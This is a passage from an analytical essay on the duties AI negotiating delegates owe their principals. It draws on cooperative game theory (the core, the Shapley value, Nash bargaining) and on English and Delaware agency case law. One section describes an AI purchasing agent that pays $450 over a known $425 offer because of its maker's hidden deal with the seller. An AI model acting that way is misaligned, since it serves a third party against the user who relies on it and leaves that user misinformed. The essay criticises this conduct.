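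The theory of coercion faces a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. That seems right for mergers too. Ana needs to compare the proposed merger with no merger to decide whether to sign at all, and with rival mergers to decide whom to sign with. To judge whether her delegate did its job, she would compare the merger with what a diligent delegate would have achieved.

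With more than two parties, "no merger" can mean either that nobody merges or that the others merge while one stays out. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, give an example in which three identical countries consider controlling pollution together. Each gets a payoff of about 2.67 if none cooperates, and about 3.46 if all three cooperate and share equally. But if only two cooperate, the third gets about 3.50, because it enjoys the cleaner air without bearing its share of the cost. A delegate that joins the three-way agreement could therefore report a large gain over no agreement, even though its country would have done slightly better by staying out while the other two cooperated.

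### A rival merger among three farms

Suppose a third neighbor, Cleo, also has a delegate, and the three delegates discuss merging all three farms. For simplicity, utility counts only gains over working alone, and the neighbors can transfer gains to each other one for one, as with money. Ana and Ben together can gain 60, Ana and Cleo 90, Ben and Cleo 40, and all three 120.

The delegates agree to a three-way merger that gives Ana 25, Ben 45 and Cleo 50. It produces the largest total available, and all three principals are better off than with no merger, so it passes the sufficiency test for everyone. But Ana and Cleo receive 75 between them, and they could have 90 by merging without Ben. A split of 35 for Ana and 55 for Cleo would make both better off than in the three-way merger.

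Economists describe this weakness with the concept of the core. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, defines it as the set of divisions that no group of participants can improve upon by leaving and relying on what it can achieve alone. The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the gains of Ana, Ben and Cleo. A division of the 120 lies in the core if nobody's gain is negative and

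*a* + *b* ≥ 60, *a* + *c* ≥ 90, *b* + *c* ≥ 40.

The division (25, 45, 50) breaks the middle condition by 15, so it lies outside the core. Ben's 45 is too much, because Ana and Cleo can make 90 without him. He adds only 30 to the total, and no division in the core gives him more than that. By the same reasoning, Cleo can get at most 60. That leaves at least 30 for Ana, but her delegate settled for 25.

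When a division is in the core, every delegate passes the comparison with the best rival merger, because nobody can offer a partner enough to make leaving worthwhile for both. But the core seldom contains only one division. Here it allows Ana anything from 30 to 80. A delegate that got her 31 would pass the comparison but might still have bargained badly.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, does give a single answer. Imagine that the three principals join one at a time, in a random order, and that each receives whatever they add to the total on arrival. The Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all the possible orders. If Ana comes first, which happens in two of the six orders, she adds nothing. If she comes second, she adds 60 when Ben is already there and 90 when Cleo is. If she comes last, she raises the total from 40 to 120, a contribution of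 80, in both of the orders that end with her. Her value is therefore

(0 + 0 + 60 + 90 + 80 + 80) / 6 ≈ 51.7.

The same calculation gives Ben about 26.7 and Cleo about 41.7. This division lies inside the core, because every pair gets more than it could make on its own.

| Pair | Gain if the pair merges alone | Share under (25, 45, 50) | Share under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 60 | 70 | 78.3 |
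| Ana and Cleo | 90 | 75 | 93.3 |
| Ben and Cleo | 40 | 95 | 68.3 |

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must distribute the whole gain, give the same amount to people who contribute the same, and give nothing to someone who contributes nothing. When two separate problems are combined, it must also give each person the sum of what they would get in each. Serrano thinks this last condition has the least moral content and mainly serves mathematical simplicity. Someone who believes in a fair-share duty could adopt the Shapley value as the required share, and would then fault Ana's delegate for accepting anything below 51.7. The comparison with rival mergers supports only the weaker complaint that Ana should have received at least 30.

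### How much a rival merger is worth

Ana and Cleo might not actually leave. Vohra and Ray argue that a breakaway group has to settle its own division, and that it will do so by the same sort of rule as the larger group. If Ana and Cleo would share the 90 equally, Cleo would get 45 by leaving. She already has 50, so she would stay, and Ana's alternative would be worthless. Not every sum on paper is a real option, then, but nothing in the example forces the two delegates to share equally. Ana's delegate can offer Cleo 55 and keep 35 for Ana. If it never made that offer, it cannot excuse itself by saying that Cleo refused.

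It is also morally doubtful that Ana should get more because she happens to have a good alternative. *Trade, Exploitation, and the Problem of Unequal Opportunity Costs* (2021) calls it implausible that people with more valuable outside options (what they can get by leaving the talks and doing something else) should get a larger part of the benefits of cooperation. If this objection is correct, the core is a bad guide to fairness. The objection does less damage to Ana's complaint, which is about her delegate's service to her, because a person who has another buyer's offer only by luck may still expect her agent to mention it.

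Outside options also work differently from the disagreement point. An earlier version of *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) discusses an argument by the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, supported by their experiments, that a threat to leave is credible only if leaving is better than accepting the deal on offer. Suppose talks with Ben are heading toward 60 for Ana. An offer of 40 from someone else gives her no extra leverage, because Ben knows she would not take it, but an offer of 70 forces him to match it or lose her. A rival merger therefore sets a minimum and has no effect on terms already above it.

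The disagreement point affects the terms even when nobody would consider going back to it, because the parties measure the surplus from it. So each party has a reason to try to change it.

### Moving the disagreement point

In his first theory of bargaining, the mathematician John Nash took the disagreement point (what each side gets without an agreement) as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) let the parties choose it. Each side first picks a threat, which it must carry out if the talks fail. The parties then divide the surplus over what they would get if both threats were carried out. They normally reach a deal, so neither has to carry out its threat, but the threats still affect the terms.

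The original two-farm case, with its curved frontier and its disagreement point at (20, 40), shows how much this can matter. If the delegates settle by the rule of equal gains, they reach (60, 80). But suppose that Ben, whose farm lies upstream, commits before the talks to diverting the stream if they fail. That would ruin Ana's crops and lower her payoff without a deal to −30, but lower Ben's by only 2. The disagreement point becomes (−30, 38), and the same rule now leads to (28, 96), where each of them gains 58. Ben's threat therefore raises his payoff from the settlement by 16 and lowers Ana's by 32. He would also benefit from the threat under the different rule that Nash used to divide the surplus.

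Measured from the new disagreement point, Ana has gained 58. Without the threat she would have reached 60 and gained only 40. Scoring delegates by their principals' gain over the disagreement point would therefore give Ana's delegate a higher mark for the worse result. A severe enough threat can also make almost any terms pass the sufficiency test.

Philosophers who write about coercion face the same problem. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off and an offer is a proposal to make them better off, so telling them apart requires a baseline. Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick considered it a threat because the slave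 would prefer the course of events that morality requires. By that standard, Ana's baseline is still 20, assuming Ben has no right to take the water. In a case closer to ordinary business, David Zimmerman described an employer who offers someone a badly paid job while preventing them from finding work elsewhere. Ben would be doing much the same if he blocked Ana's talks with Cleo and then offered Ana 25.

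A moral baseline won't cover every case, because a party can lower someone else's disagreement point without doing anything wrong. Vohra and Ray describe three identical firms racing to make the same invention. Without alliances, each can expect less than a third of the prize's value. If two of them join forces and work much better together than apart, they can expect more than two thirds between them, and almost all of it when the benefits of working together are very large. The third firm is then left with very little, although nobody has threatened it. An alliance of all three can survive only if it treats the identical firms unequally, since any two that are offered too little could leave together. A firm may therefore get a smaller share even if its delegate worked as hard as the others.

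Timing matters even more when one party signs up the others in turn. Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, study a party that offers contracts to several others, whose outside options get worse as more of them sign. If it can approach each only once, it makes good offers to some at the start, then approaches the rest one by one on terms close to the lowest outside option. If it can come back repeatedly, the others can hold out for a while but eventually accept less than they had before anyone signed. Suppose Ben's joint agent absorbed a valley of farms in this way. An owner who signed late would be better off than if they had refused that day, so a check at each signing would show a gain, even though the owner would be worse off than before the first merger.

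Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, explains why the party making the offers would want this. Its profit equals the total surplus minus what the others would get by refusing, so it gains by making refusal worse. In one example, a monopolist pays customers to promise not to buy from a rival. Each signature makes it less likely that a rival will enter the market, which makes refusing less valuable for the remaining customers. If the monopolist could design the contracts freely, it would propose an efficient deal and threaten anyone who refused with the harshest punishment available, and everyone would accept. Genicot (2002), in *Bonded labor and serfdom*, reaches a related conclusion that when people choose servitude because they have nothing better, the existence of the practice can be the reason they lack alternatives.

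A gain over a point that the counterparty has lowered is therefore weak evidence that a delegate served its principal well. It isn't evidence of bad service either, since even a good delegate may be unable to stop Ben from merging with someone else. The delegate's conduct before the point fell is better evidence. Ana could ask whether it saw the danger, tried to secure her water rights or an early place in the merger, and told her that waiting would leave her worse off.

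### The defender's reply

Someone who favors the sufficiency view can accept all this and still object to using rival mergers as the comparison. Rival mergers are often speculative, and an existing offer may lapse while the delegate looks for them. Above all, a delegate can never show that it found the best conceivable merger, because there might have been a better one that nobody thought of. Courts face a similar difficulty when a client complains that an agent missed a better offer. A gain over the no-merger outcome at least seems possible to check.

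The reply succeeds against a duty to find the best conceivable merger. Sometimes no merger could satisfy that duty, even if everyone knew everything. A division is in the core only if each pair of farms gets at least what it could gain without the third, which is 60, 90 or 40 depending on the pair. Adding these three conditions counts each farm twice, so the total gain must be at least (60 + 90 + 40) / 2 = 95. If the three farms could gain only 94 together, the three-way merger would still produce more than any other arrangement. But however the delegates divided the 94, some pair could do better by leaving, and both of that pair's delegates would be in breach. Serrano's simplest example is a vote in which any two of three players can take the whole prize. However the prize is divided, two players would gain by making a new deal without the third.

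Searching also gets harder as the number of parties grows. With 16 parties, Ana could belong to more than 32,000 different groups that include at least one other person but not everyone. Early tests of whether language models can form stable groups have had modest results. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. The groups were stable in 73.2 percent of cases when the agents looked several steps ahead, and in 58.4 percent when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. "Stable" here means only that no agent wants to move on its own. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) similarly checks whether each agent would rather join another existing group or work alone. The merger at (25, 45, 50) would pass, since anyone who left alone would get nothing. A delegate that checked only for such moves would miss the move that matters to Ana, leaving with Cleo.

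In Ana's case, though, the reply is weak. Cleo's delegate is already taking part in the talks, so Cleo is not a speculative partner. A merger with Cleo could raise Ana from 25 to 35. If asking about it lost Ana 1 unit through delay, it would be worth asking if the chance of success was better than one in ten. If Ben walked out in anger, that would not be a disaster, since Ana and Cleo would still have 90 to share instead of 75.

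The no-merger outcome is also less certain than the reply implies. Like a rival merger, it never happened, so any account of it is a guess. It may be much harder to establish what Ana's farm would have earned over the next twenty years without a merger than what Cleo would have accepted last week, especially if Cleo's delegate kept a record.

So the defender's points are good reasons not to hold a delegate to the best rival merger in every case. They do not justify using the no-merger outcome as the comparison instead, because comparing the delegate with a diligent agent already accounts for uncertainty and the effort of searching. That standard excuses a delegate that never heard of the distant landowner who would have given Ana 40, but not one that negotiated with Cleo and never asked.

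## What courts require of an agent who could have obtained more

English courts have applied a standard close to that of the diligent agent for about a century, mostly in disputes between property owners and estate agents. Typically an owner names a price, an agent finds a buyer who will pay it, and the sale goes through. The owner then learns that someone might have paid more, and either sues the agent or refuses to pay the commission. The owner's position is much like Ana's. The sale brought in more than the owner's reservation value, and the owner is complaining about a part of the surplus that went to somebody else.

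In practice, some of these owners win and some lose, for reasons that have little to do with how well they did in the sale. They would always lose if an agent only had to beat the reservation value, and would nearly always win if an agent had to get the highest price any buyer could be persuaded to pay.

### A higher offer that the owner never heard about

The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Keppel v. Wheeler and Another* (1926, reported 1927). In May 1925 Keppel instructed a firm of estate agents to sell a block of flats in London. He told them to ask for £6,500 but said he would consider £6,000. The next day a man named Essam offered £6,150, and Keppel gladly accepted "subject to contract". In English law those words meant that neither side was bound until they exchanged formal contracts, which they did on June 11.

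About a week before the exchange, a tenant of the flats named Daniel offered £6,750. The agents had sent Daniel the details on Keppel's behalf, but he had been away from home. Atkins, who was handling the sale for the firm, did not tell Keppel about the offer. Instead, he telephoned Essam and asked him whether he would like to resell at a profit. Essam held out for more, and Daniel eventually agreed to pay him £6,950.

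Keppel sued the agents for not telling him, and they counterclaimed for their commission. They argued that their duty had ended when they introduced a willing buyer and Keppel accepted the offer. All three judges disagreed, holding that they remained Keppel's agents until the parties exchanged contracts and had to pass on any better offer that reached them before then. Lord Justice Bankes added that they did not have to look for other buyers.

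The court awarded Keppel £591, which was the £600 difference between the two offers less the 1.5 percent commission he would have paid on the extra money. Keppel had not given evidence, so it was not certain that he would have taken the higher offer. Lord Justice Atkin thought it likely that he would have, and said that the agents had to prove otherwise. The court used £6,750 as the higher offer because Daniel had offered that much without hesitation. The price Daniel finally agreed to pay was £800 above Essam's offer, but the court did not award that full difference. It compensated Keppel for an offer his agents already had, rather than for the most that Daniel could be brought to pay.

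The agents won their counterclaim and kept their commission. Atkin explained that an agent who breaches a fiduciary duty forfeits all payment "in practically every case", but an agent who commits another, less serious breach in good faith can still claim the fee if the client has had the benefit of the sale. On his account, Keppel's agents had broken their contract by leaving part of the job undone. The court did not treat this as a betrayal, though they had to pay Keppel for what their mistake cost him.

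That result fits the sufficiency view if the view is only about loyalty. Keppel got £150 more than the lowest figure he had named, and the judges accepted that his agents were honest. But the case would give little help to a delegate that defends itself by citing its principal's gain, because the agents had to pay Keppel almost four times that £150.

The agents' good faith is also less obvious than the result suggests. Atkins's note of a telephone call with Essam records a £120 commission for the firm on the resale to Daniel, so the agents stood to earn money from the same transaction that cost their client £600. The judges treated the episode as an honest misunderstanding of when an agent's duty ends. Another court might have seen a conflict of interest, and the agents would then probably have lost their commission as well.

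### A sale at the full asking price

Daniel had made Keppel's agents a definite offer, but in *John D Wood & Co (Residential & Agricultural) Ltd v Knatchbull* (2002), reported in the Estates Gazette, nobody had offered the owner more than the price he took. In June 2001 Michael Knatchbull asked the agents John D Wood to sell his house, 1 Horbury Mews in Notting Hill, London, and they advised an asking price of £1.5 million. He turned down offers of £1.4 million and £1.45 million before a buyer agreed to pay the full price.

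On August 13, while that sale was still subject to contract, the agents learned that number 4, in the same terrace, was on the market for £1.95 million. The staff member who heard this thought the price very high and did not tell Knatchbull. Knatchbull exchanged contracts on August 22. The next day he saw an advertisement for number 4 and called the agents, clearly angry. That same day the owner of number 4 received an offer of £1.8 million, which he later accepted.

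Knatchbull lost the first of his two complaints, that the agents should have advised a higher asking price. Judge Heppel found that the house had been worth about £1.7 million, £200,000 more than Knatchbull got for it, but held that the advice was not negligent. The agents had less information than the experts who testified at the trial, and the judge allowed them a margin of error of about 10 percent.

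Knatchbull won on the second complaint, that the agents had kept quiet about number 4. The judge held that an agent who learns of a significant event in the market that might influence the client's instructions must tell the client and give advice. He rejected a broader duty to report all information that might conceivably be relevant. The agents' own expert witness said that it would have been prudent to pass the news on, but that he could understand why a busy office had not done so, an excuse that an AI delegate could hardly use.

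Under the two rulings, liability depends on the agents' conduct, not on the sale price alone. If number 4 had come on the market a month later, Knatchbull would have sold the same house at the same price, £200,000 below its value, and would have had no claim. He won because his agents knew number 4 was on the market and did not tell him, and the information would have changed his mind.

Knatchbull could not prove that he would have found a buyer at £1.7 million, so the judge awarded damages for the loss of a chance. Knatchbull first had to show that he would probably have called off the sale if he had known about number 4. The judge accepted this because Knatchbull was in no hurry to sell and had reacted strongly as soon as he found out. He then had to show a real rather than speculative chance that a buyer would have paid more. The judge put the chance of selling for about £1.7 million by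 the end of May 2002 at two in three. Two thirds of £200,000 is about £133,000, and the judge valued the lost chance at £120,000 after allowing for contingencies.

The judge deducted £56,625 from that sum because Knatchbull had had the use of the £1.5 million for nine months, and £3,525 for the extra commission and tax he would have paid on a higher price. That left slightly less than £60,000. Knatchbull also owed the agents their commission of £44,062.50, which he had never disputed.

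A court could value Ana's loss in the same way. If it found a two-in-three chance that Ben would have accepted (60, 80), Ana's lost chance would be worth about 21 units, which is two-thirds of the 32 she missed by settling at (28, 96).

The case also shows a problem with judging an agent's work by the principal's reservation value. Knatchbull was content with £1.5 million because his agents had told him it was a realistic price. News of number 4 would have raised the lowest price he was willing to take. By saying nothing, the agents kept that price low and easily reached it. A delegate could do the same to Ana without lying. Her reservation value is useful for judging her delegate only if it is the one she would have had if she had known what the delegate knew.

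Discussing the case in *Agents come under fire*, in the Estates Gazette, law professor John Murdoch called the duty to inform "utterly sensible". He noted that some of the judge's remarks might even make agents liable for missing market news they should have discovered. But he criticized the 10 percent margin. Courts already disagree about using such a margin to judge formal valuations, and an asking price is not a valuation, since an owner may start high to see what happens. The criticism seems right, because a careless agent can be wrong by less than 10 percent, and a careful one can be wrong by more if the house is unusual.

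### What "the best possible price" means

The most quoted statement of a selling agent's duty sounds much more demanding than these results. In *Dunton Properties Ltd v Coles Knapp & Kennedy Ltd* (1959), Lord Evershed said that agents selling a property must, in broad terms, do "all that they can as professional men" to get their principals "the best possible price". This is a duty of effort, because it requires only what professionals can do. The phrase "the best possible price" would create a largest-share duty if it stood alone. Lord Justice Sargant had similarly qualified the duty in *Keppel*, describing the agents' task as getting the best price "which could reasonably be obtained".

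The difference between the two readings decided a dispute over a country house in Oxfordshire, reported in the Estates Gazette's *Knight Frank & Rutley v Randolph*. In 1989 Denys Randolph put the house on the market through two firms with a guide price of £900,000, though he privately hoped for £1 million. David Potter, a businessman, bid £765,000 and then £805,000. He told the agents that he would not go higher, but asked them to keep him informed. A second bidder, Pither, went up to £875,000. Randolph then took over the talks with Pither and agreed on £900,000.

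Nicky Althaus, who was dealing with Potter for Knight Frank & Rutley, had not told Potter about the £875,000 bid. When Potter's secretary rang to ask about any developments, Althaus did not report the call to Randolph. Potter found out about the deal with Pither just in time, persuaded Randolph to get out of it, and bought the house for £925,000. Randolph paid the other firm but refused to pay Knight Frank & Rutley. He said he might have got another £50,000 to £100,000 without their mistakes.

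Mr Justice Macpherson quoted Evershed's formula, then asked whether Althaus had acted with reasonable care and found that she had. Althaus accepted that, in hindsight, it had probably been wrong not to tell Potter about the higher bid. But Potter had said he would stick at £805,000, and she had every reason to believe him. The secretary's call gave her no sign that he had changed his mind. The judge also thought £925,000 was a good price for a house that few people wanted, and said he would have awarded no damages even if he had found a breach.

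Potter privately thought he might go as high as £950,000 or £975,000, so the agents might have got up to £50,000 more from him. Under a duty to get the largest share, they would have fallen short. The court did not hold that against them, because Potter had not told them he might go that high. The judge compared negotiation to poker and did not blame Potter for hiding his cards. Ben can likewise hide that he would accept anything above 40. Ana's delegate may never learn this, and no court that followed *Randolph* would blame it for failing to get her 91.7.

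This also explains why Keppel won and Randolph lost, although both complained that an agent had failed to pass on information. Keppel's agents had a firm offer of £600 more, which any owner would have wanted to hear about. Randolph's agent, Althaus, had a vague inquiry from someone who had apparently dropped out.

None of these judges asked how a buyer and a seller ought to divide the gain from a sale, so the cases offer no direct support for a fair-share duty either. The judges didn't need to ask because they could get a figure from other evidence, such as Daniel's offer or the prices of other houses in the mews. Ana and Ben have no rival bid or similar mergers to compare with theirs. A judge could still decide whether Ana's delegate had tried hard enough, but would find it much harder to say what a proper effort would have obtained.

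### When the agent also works for someone else

Keppel's agents learned of the better offer while working for him, but the agents in *Kelly v. Cooper* (1993) learned something valuable while working for another client. The Privy Council in London heard that case as Bermuda's final court of appeal.

Horace Kelly and his next-door neighbor, Brant, used the same agents to sell their houses on the Bermuda coast. In April 1985 the agents showed both houses to Ross Perot. Perot offered $2 million for Brant's house, and Brant accepted. On the same day Perot offered $2.5 million for Kelly's. When Kelly asked one of the agents whether Perot might pay more, she said she thought not, but that Kelly could make a counteroffer. The agents never told him that Perot was also buying Brant's house. Kelly accepted the offer. When he learned of the other purchase after the sale, he refused to pay the agents'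 commission of $125,000.

The Privy Council agreed with Kelly that Perot's interest in the other house was important, because someone who wants two adjoining houses may pay more than the ordinary price. But it held that the agents had done nothing wrong. An agent's duties depend on the contract with the client, including unwritten terms that a court will imply. Kelly knew that estate agents sell many people's houses at once and receive confidential information from all of them, so his contract had to allow the agents to act for competing sellers and keep each seller's secrets. They had learned of Perot's interest while acting for Brant, so they could not tell Kelly about it without Brant's consent.

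The trial judge had awarded Kelly $200,000, or 8 percent of the price. The Privy Council thought Kelly had not proved any real loss. At most he had lost a chance to negotiate, and he had brought no evidence of what Perot would have done if asked for more. The only valuation put the house at $2.1 million to $2.3 million, less than Perot had paid. Neither Kelly nor Keppel had testified, but Keppel could point to a definite offer.

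The agents kept their commission. The Privy Council added that they would have kept it even if they had breached a fiduciary duty, provided that they had been honest, and it cited *Keppel* as an example of an honest fiduciary breach. Atkin had described the breach in *Keppel* as one of contract, and had said that an agent who breaches a fiduciary duty nearly always loses the commission. Judges therefore disagree about whether to call this duty contractual or fiduciary, as they also disagree about what to call the duty of care. Under either name, the honest agent in *Keppel* is liable for the loss but keeps the commission.

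Jeremiah (1993), in *Implied Terms Override Agent's Duty to Obtain Best Possible Price*, pointed out that earlier cases had stated the duty broadly and never made it depend on the terms of a particular contract. In Jeremiah's view, the duty survives *Kelly*, but confidentiality overrides it when an agent acts for competing sellers. The decision in *Kelly* suited the way estate agents work, but it also means that clients can have a weaker right to a good price than Evershed's words suggest, without having read or signed anything that says so.

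A company that ran delegates for thousands of people could use this reasoning. If it ran both Ana's and Cleo's delegates, it could argue that Ana's delegate had no right to know what Cleo had said in confidence about her plans. But confidentiality would not have stopped Ana's delegate from making Cleo an offer, just as nothing stopped Kelly from making Perot a counteroffer.

*Kelly* would be less help to a company that ran the delegates of both Ana and Ben. The Privy Council contrasted estate agents with the insurance brokers in an earlier case, who had arranged a client's policy. When the client made a claim, the brokers obtained a report on it on the insurers' instructions, then refused to show the client the report. This breached their duty because nothing in the client's contract implied that they could also work for the insurers. People who hire an estate agent expect it to act for other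 sellers, but not for the buyer. Ana and Ben are on opposite sides of the same bargain, so they are more like the client and the insurers than like Kelly and Brant.

### Trustees and company directors

An estate agent who hears of a better offer can pass it on and let the owner decide. Ana's delegate has authority to settle without asking her, and in that respect it is more like a trustee, who makes decisions about other people's property. In *Buttle v Saunders*, an English case from 1950, trustees had agreed to sell trust property but had not yet signed a binding contract when a better offer arrived. They felt honor bound to keep to the first deal, but Mr Justice Wynn-Parry held that they had to consider and explore the new offer. He thought it was to people's credit if they kept their word at their own expense when selling their own property, but trustees have an "overriding duty to obtain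 the best price which they can" for their beneficiaries.

Even this duty does not oblige trustees to take every higher offer, however late it comes. Wynn-Parry said they could act with proper prudence, and reminded them that a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush. By that standard, Ana's delegate could accept 28 for her because it had good reason to think Ben would otherwise walk away, but not merely because it had already told Ben it would accept and going back on that would be awkward.

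Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, imposes a similar duty on directors. Since *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), its courts have required directors who sell control of a company for cash to seek the best value reasonably available to its shareholders. In December 2018 the software company Mindbody (2018) announced that the private equity firm Vista would buy it for $36.50 a share, 68 percent above the last closing price. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation* (2023) still found that the company's founder and chief executive, Richard Stollmeyer, had breached his duty to the shareholders. He wanted cash quickly and hoped to stay on as chief executive under Vista, so he gave Vista a head start over other bidders and did not fully inform his own board. The shareholders asked for damages based on a price of $40, the most that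 Vista's negotiators had authority to bid. The court doubted that Vista would have gone that high, found that it would have paid $37.50, and ordered Stollmeyer to pay $1 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court, in *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation* (2024), upheld the award and agreed that Stollmeyer had been disloyal, though it cleared Vista of helping him mislead the shareholders. It also repeated that directors' decisions must be reasonable but need not be perfect.

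### A missed price and a hidden deal

Mindbody's shareholders lost a dollar a share because their chief executive had a conflict of interest. Nobody suggested that Knatchbull's agents had a conflict, but he still lost his chance of a better price. The two complaints are easy to confuse, especially when a single purchase gives rise to both.

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a user who tells an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The user may never know about the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai conclude that a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

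The purchase would pass Liu's loyalty check, which depends only on the reservation value, because the user paid $50 less than the limit. That is a serious gap in the check. Riedl and Desai are right to call the purchase disloyal, because the agent knew about the lower price and passed it over for the sake of its maker's deal. But part of their explanation goes too far. They write that loyalty can be understood as maximizing the benefit to the principal above all else. By that standard, any agent that missed the $425 offer would be disloyal, whatever the reason, and the estate agent cases don't support this.

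A company can build this kind of preference into an AI agent without the user noticing. Companies that deploy language models usually add their own instructions, known as a system prompt, to the user's. Riedl and Desai note that the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 ranked a platform's instructions above the user's. They also imagine an agent that pays more because it was trained to prefer a seller committed to ending animal cruelty. Nobody receives a commission in that case, but the agent still spends the user's money on a purpose the user did not choose.

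Changing the facts slightly separates the two complaints. The last column gives the remedy that a court would probably order against a human agent.

| What the agent did | Missed price | Conflict of interest | Probable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessly overlooked the $425 offer and paid $450 | $25 | No | $25 in damages, but the agent keeps its fee |
| Paid $450 after a proper search that did not turn up the $425 offer | $25 | No | None |
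| Chose $450 because of the deal with the seller | $25 | Yes | $25 in damages, and the agent may lose its fee and anything the seller paid it |
| Bought at $425 from a seller with whom it had a secret deal | None | Yes | No damages for the price, but the agent may lose its fee and anything the seller paid it |

In the last case the user paid the lowest price on offer and could not bring a claim like Keppel's, but the secret deal would still be a breach of loyalty.

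## How bargaining theory divides the surplus, and whether loyalty requires its answer

Bargaining theory may supply the figure that a court would lack in Ana's case. For years economists tended to think that no theory could predict how two people would divide a surplus, because the result depended on a vague notion of bargaining ability. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that four assumptions single out one division. If delegates owed their principals that division, Ana could compare her delegate's result with a definite figure.

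### The Nash solution

Nash imagined two highly rational people, equally good at bargaining, who each know what the other wants. He required the rule that divides their gains to meet four conditions:

- Efficiency: the rule never picks an outcome if both parties could do better.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are identical, so are their gains.
- Independence of units: the rule picks the same deal whatever scale each party uses to measure its utility.
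- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable, but the one the rule picked is still available, the rule still picks it.

Without the third condition, a party could gain by rescaling its utilities. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* raises this objection to the rule of adding up everyone's utility. A joint agent that maximized *a* + *b* for the two farms would give each about 70.7. If Ana's delegate doubled all the utilities it reported for her, the agent would maximize 2*a* + *b* and give her about 89.4, although nothing about her farm or her wishes had changed.

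The fourth condition has caused the most argument. Suppose a water permit prevents the joint agent from giving Ana more than 70. If the rule would have given her less than 70 without the permit, the permit should not change the deal.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the outcome with the largest product of gains, which for the two farms is the point on the frontier where

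(*a* − 20) × (*b* − 40)

is largest. One more small unit for Ana costs Ben *a*/*b* units, so the product stops rising when

*a* × (*a* − 20) = *b* × (*b* − 40).

Together with *a*² + *b*² = 10,000, this gives about (64.1, 76.8). Ana gains 44.1 and Ben gains 36.8, and the product of their gains is about 1,621. At (28, 96), they gain 8 and 56, and the product is 448.

Maximizing the product of the gains follows from the conditions. The third condition lets us measure Ana's gain in units of 44.1 and Ben's in units of 36.8, so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No reachable pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the delegates could mix it at random with (1, 1), and some of the mixtures would have a product above 1, the maximum. In a larger problem where the parties could reach every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less, their positions would be identical,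 so efficiency and symmetry would pick (1, 1). The real problem is this larger one with some outcomes removed and (1, 1) still available, so by the fourth condition its solution is also (1, 1).

### Two rival solutions

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept the first three conditions and replaced the fourth. They objected that under Nash's rule a party can get less when its possibilities improve.

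Suppose that Ana and Ben can each gain 75, or that either can gain 100 if the other gains nothing, and that they can also mix these outcomes. Nash's rule gives them 75 each. A new technique then lets Ana gain 70 while Ben gains 100. For any amount Ben gains, Ana can now gain at least as much as she could before. But Nash's rule moves to the new outcome, because the product of the two gains is largest there, and Ana drops from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement condition rules this out. If one party's highest possible gain stays the same, and the other party can now get at least as much as before for each amount the first might gain, the other party must not lose.

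The resulting rule gives each party the same fraction of their highest possible gain. Ana could gain at most 71.7 without pushing Ben below 40, and Ben could gain at most 58.0 without pushing Ana below 20. When Ana ends up with about 64.7 and Ben with about 76.2, each gains 62 percent of their maximum.

The water permit example shows a drawback of this rule. If Ana can never have more than 70, her highest possible gain falls to 50, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (56.6, 82.4). She loses 8 units because the limit rules out outcomes she would not have received anyway. Defenders of the Nash solution will find this absurd, but defenders of Kalai–Smorodinsky can answer that what people might have had is a reasonable measure of how much they are giving up.

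The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal gains, which here means (60, 80). It gives up the independence of units, because gains can be called equal only if Ana's units and Ben's measure the same thing. But in exchange, it guarantees that neither party loses when the set of possible outcomes grows and the disagreement point stays where it is. The solution is sensitive to how the delegates report utility. If Ana's delegate doubled all her numbers, the joint agent would count her gain as twice its true size, and the deal would move to (44.7, 89.4) on the original scale. The solution can also be wasteful. If the joint agent could give Ana no more than 50, equal gains would hold Ben to 70, although he could have 86.6 without reducing Ana's share.

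| Rule | Ana | Ben | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product of gains | Part of highest possible gain (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 64.1 | 76.8 | 44.1 | 36.8 | 1,621 | 62%, 63% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 64.7 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 36.2 | 1,620 | 62%, 62% |
| Egalitarian | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 56%, 69% |
| The merger the delegates chose | 28 | 96 | 8 | 56 | 448 | 11%, 97% |

The three solutions give Ana between 60 and 64.7, while the merger at (28, 96) gives her only 28. Her delegate can't defend the merger by citing theorists' disagreement about fair division, because the solutions differ here by less than 5 units and the merger leaves her more than 30 below the lowest of them. On a more lopsided frontier, the solutions can differ much more, and the choice between them would matter more.

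The weights support the same conclusion. According to *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, Lloyd Shapley distinguished "efficiency" weights, for which an outcome has the highest weighted total, from "equity" weights, which make the parties' weighted gains equal. At the Nash solution, one pair of weights meets both conditions. Ana's weight is about 0.455 and Ben's 0.545, and multiplying each gain by its weight gives about 20 for both. At (28, 96), the same calculation gives 1.8 for Ana and 43.4 for Ben. The ratio between these weighted gains would stay the same if either party changed its units, whereas a weight of 0.23 on its own would not.

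### Why weights may fail to fix the division

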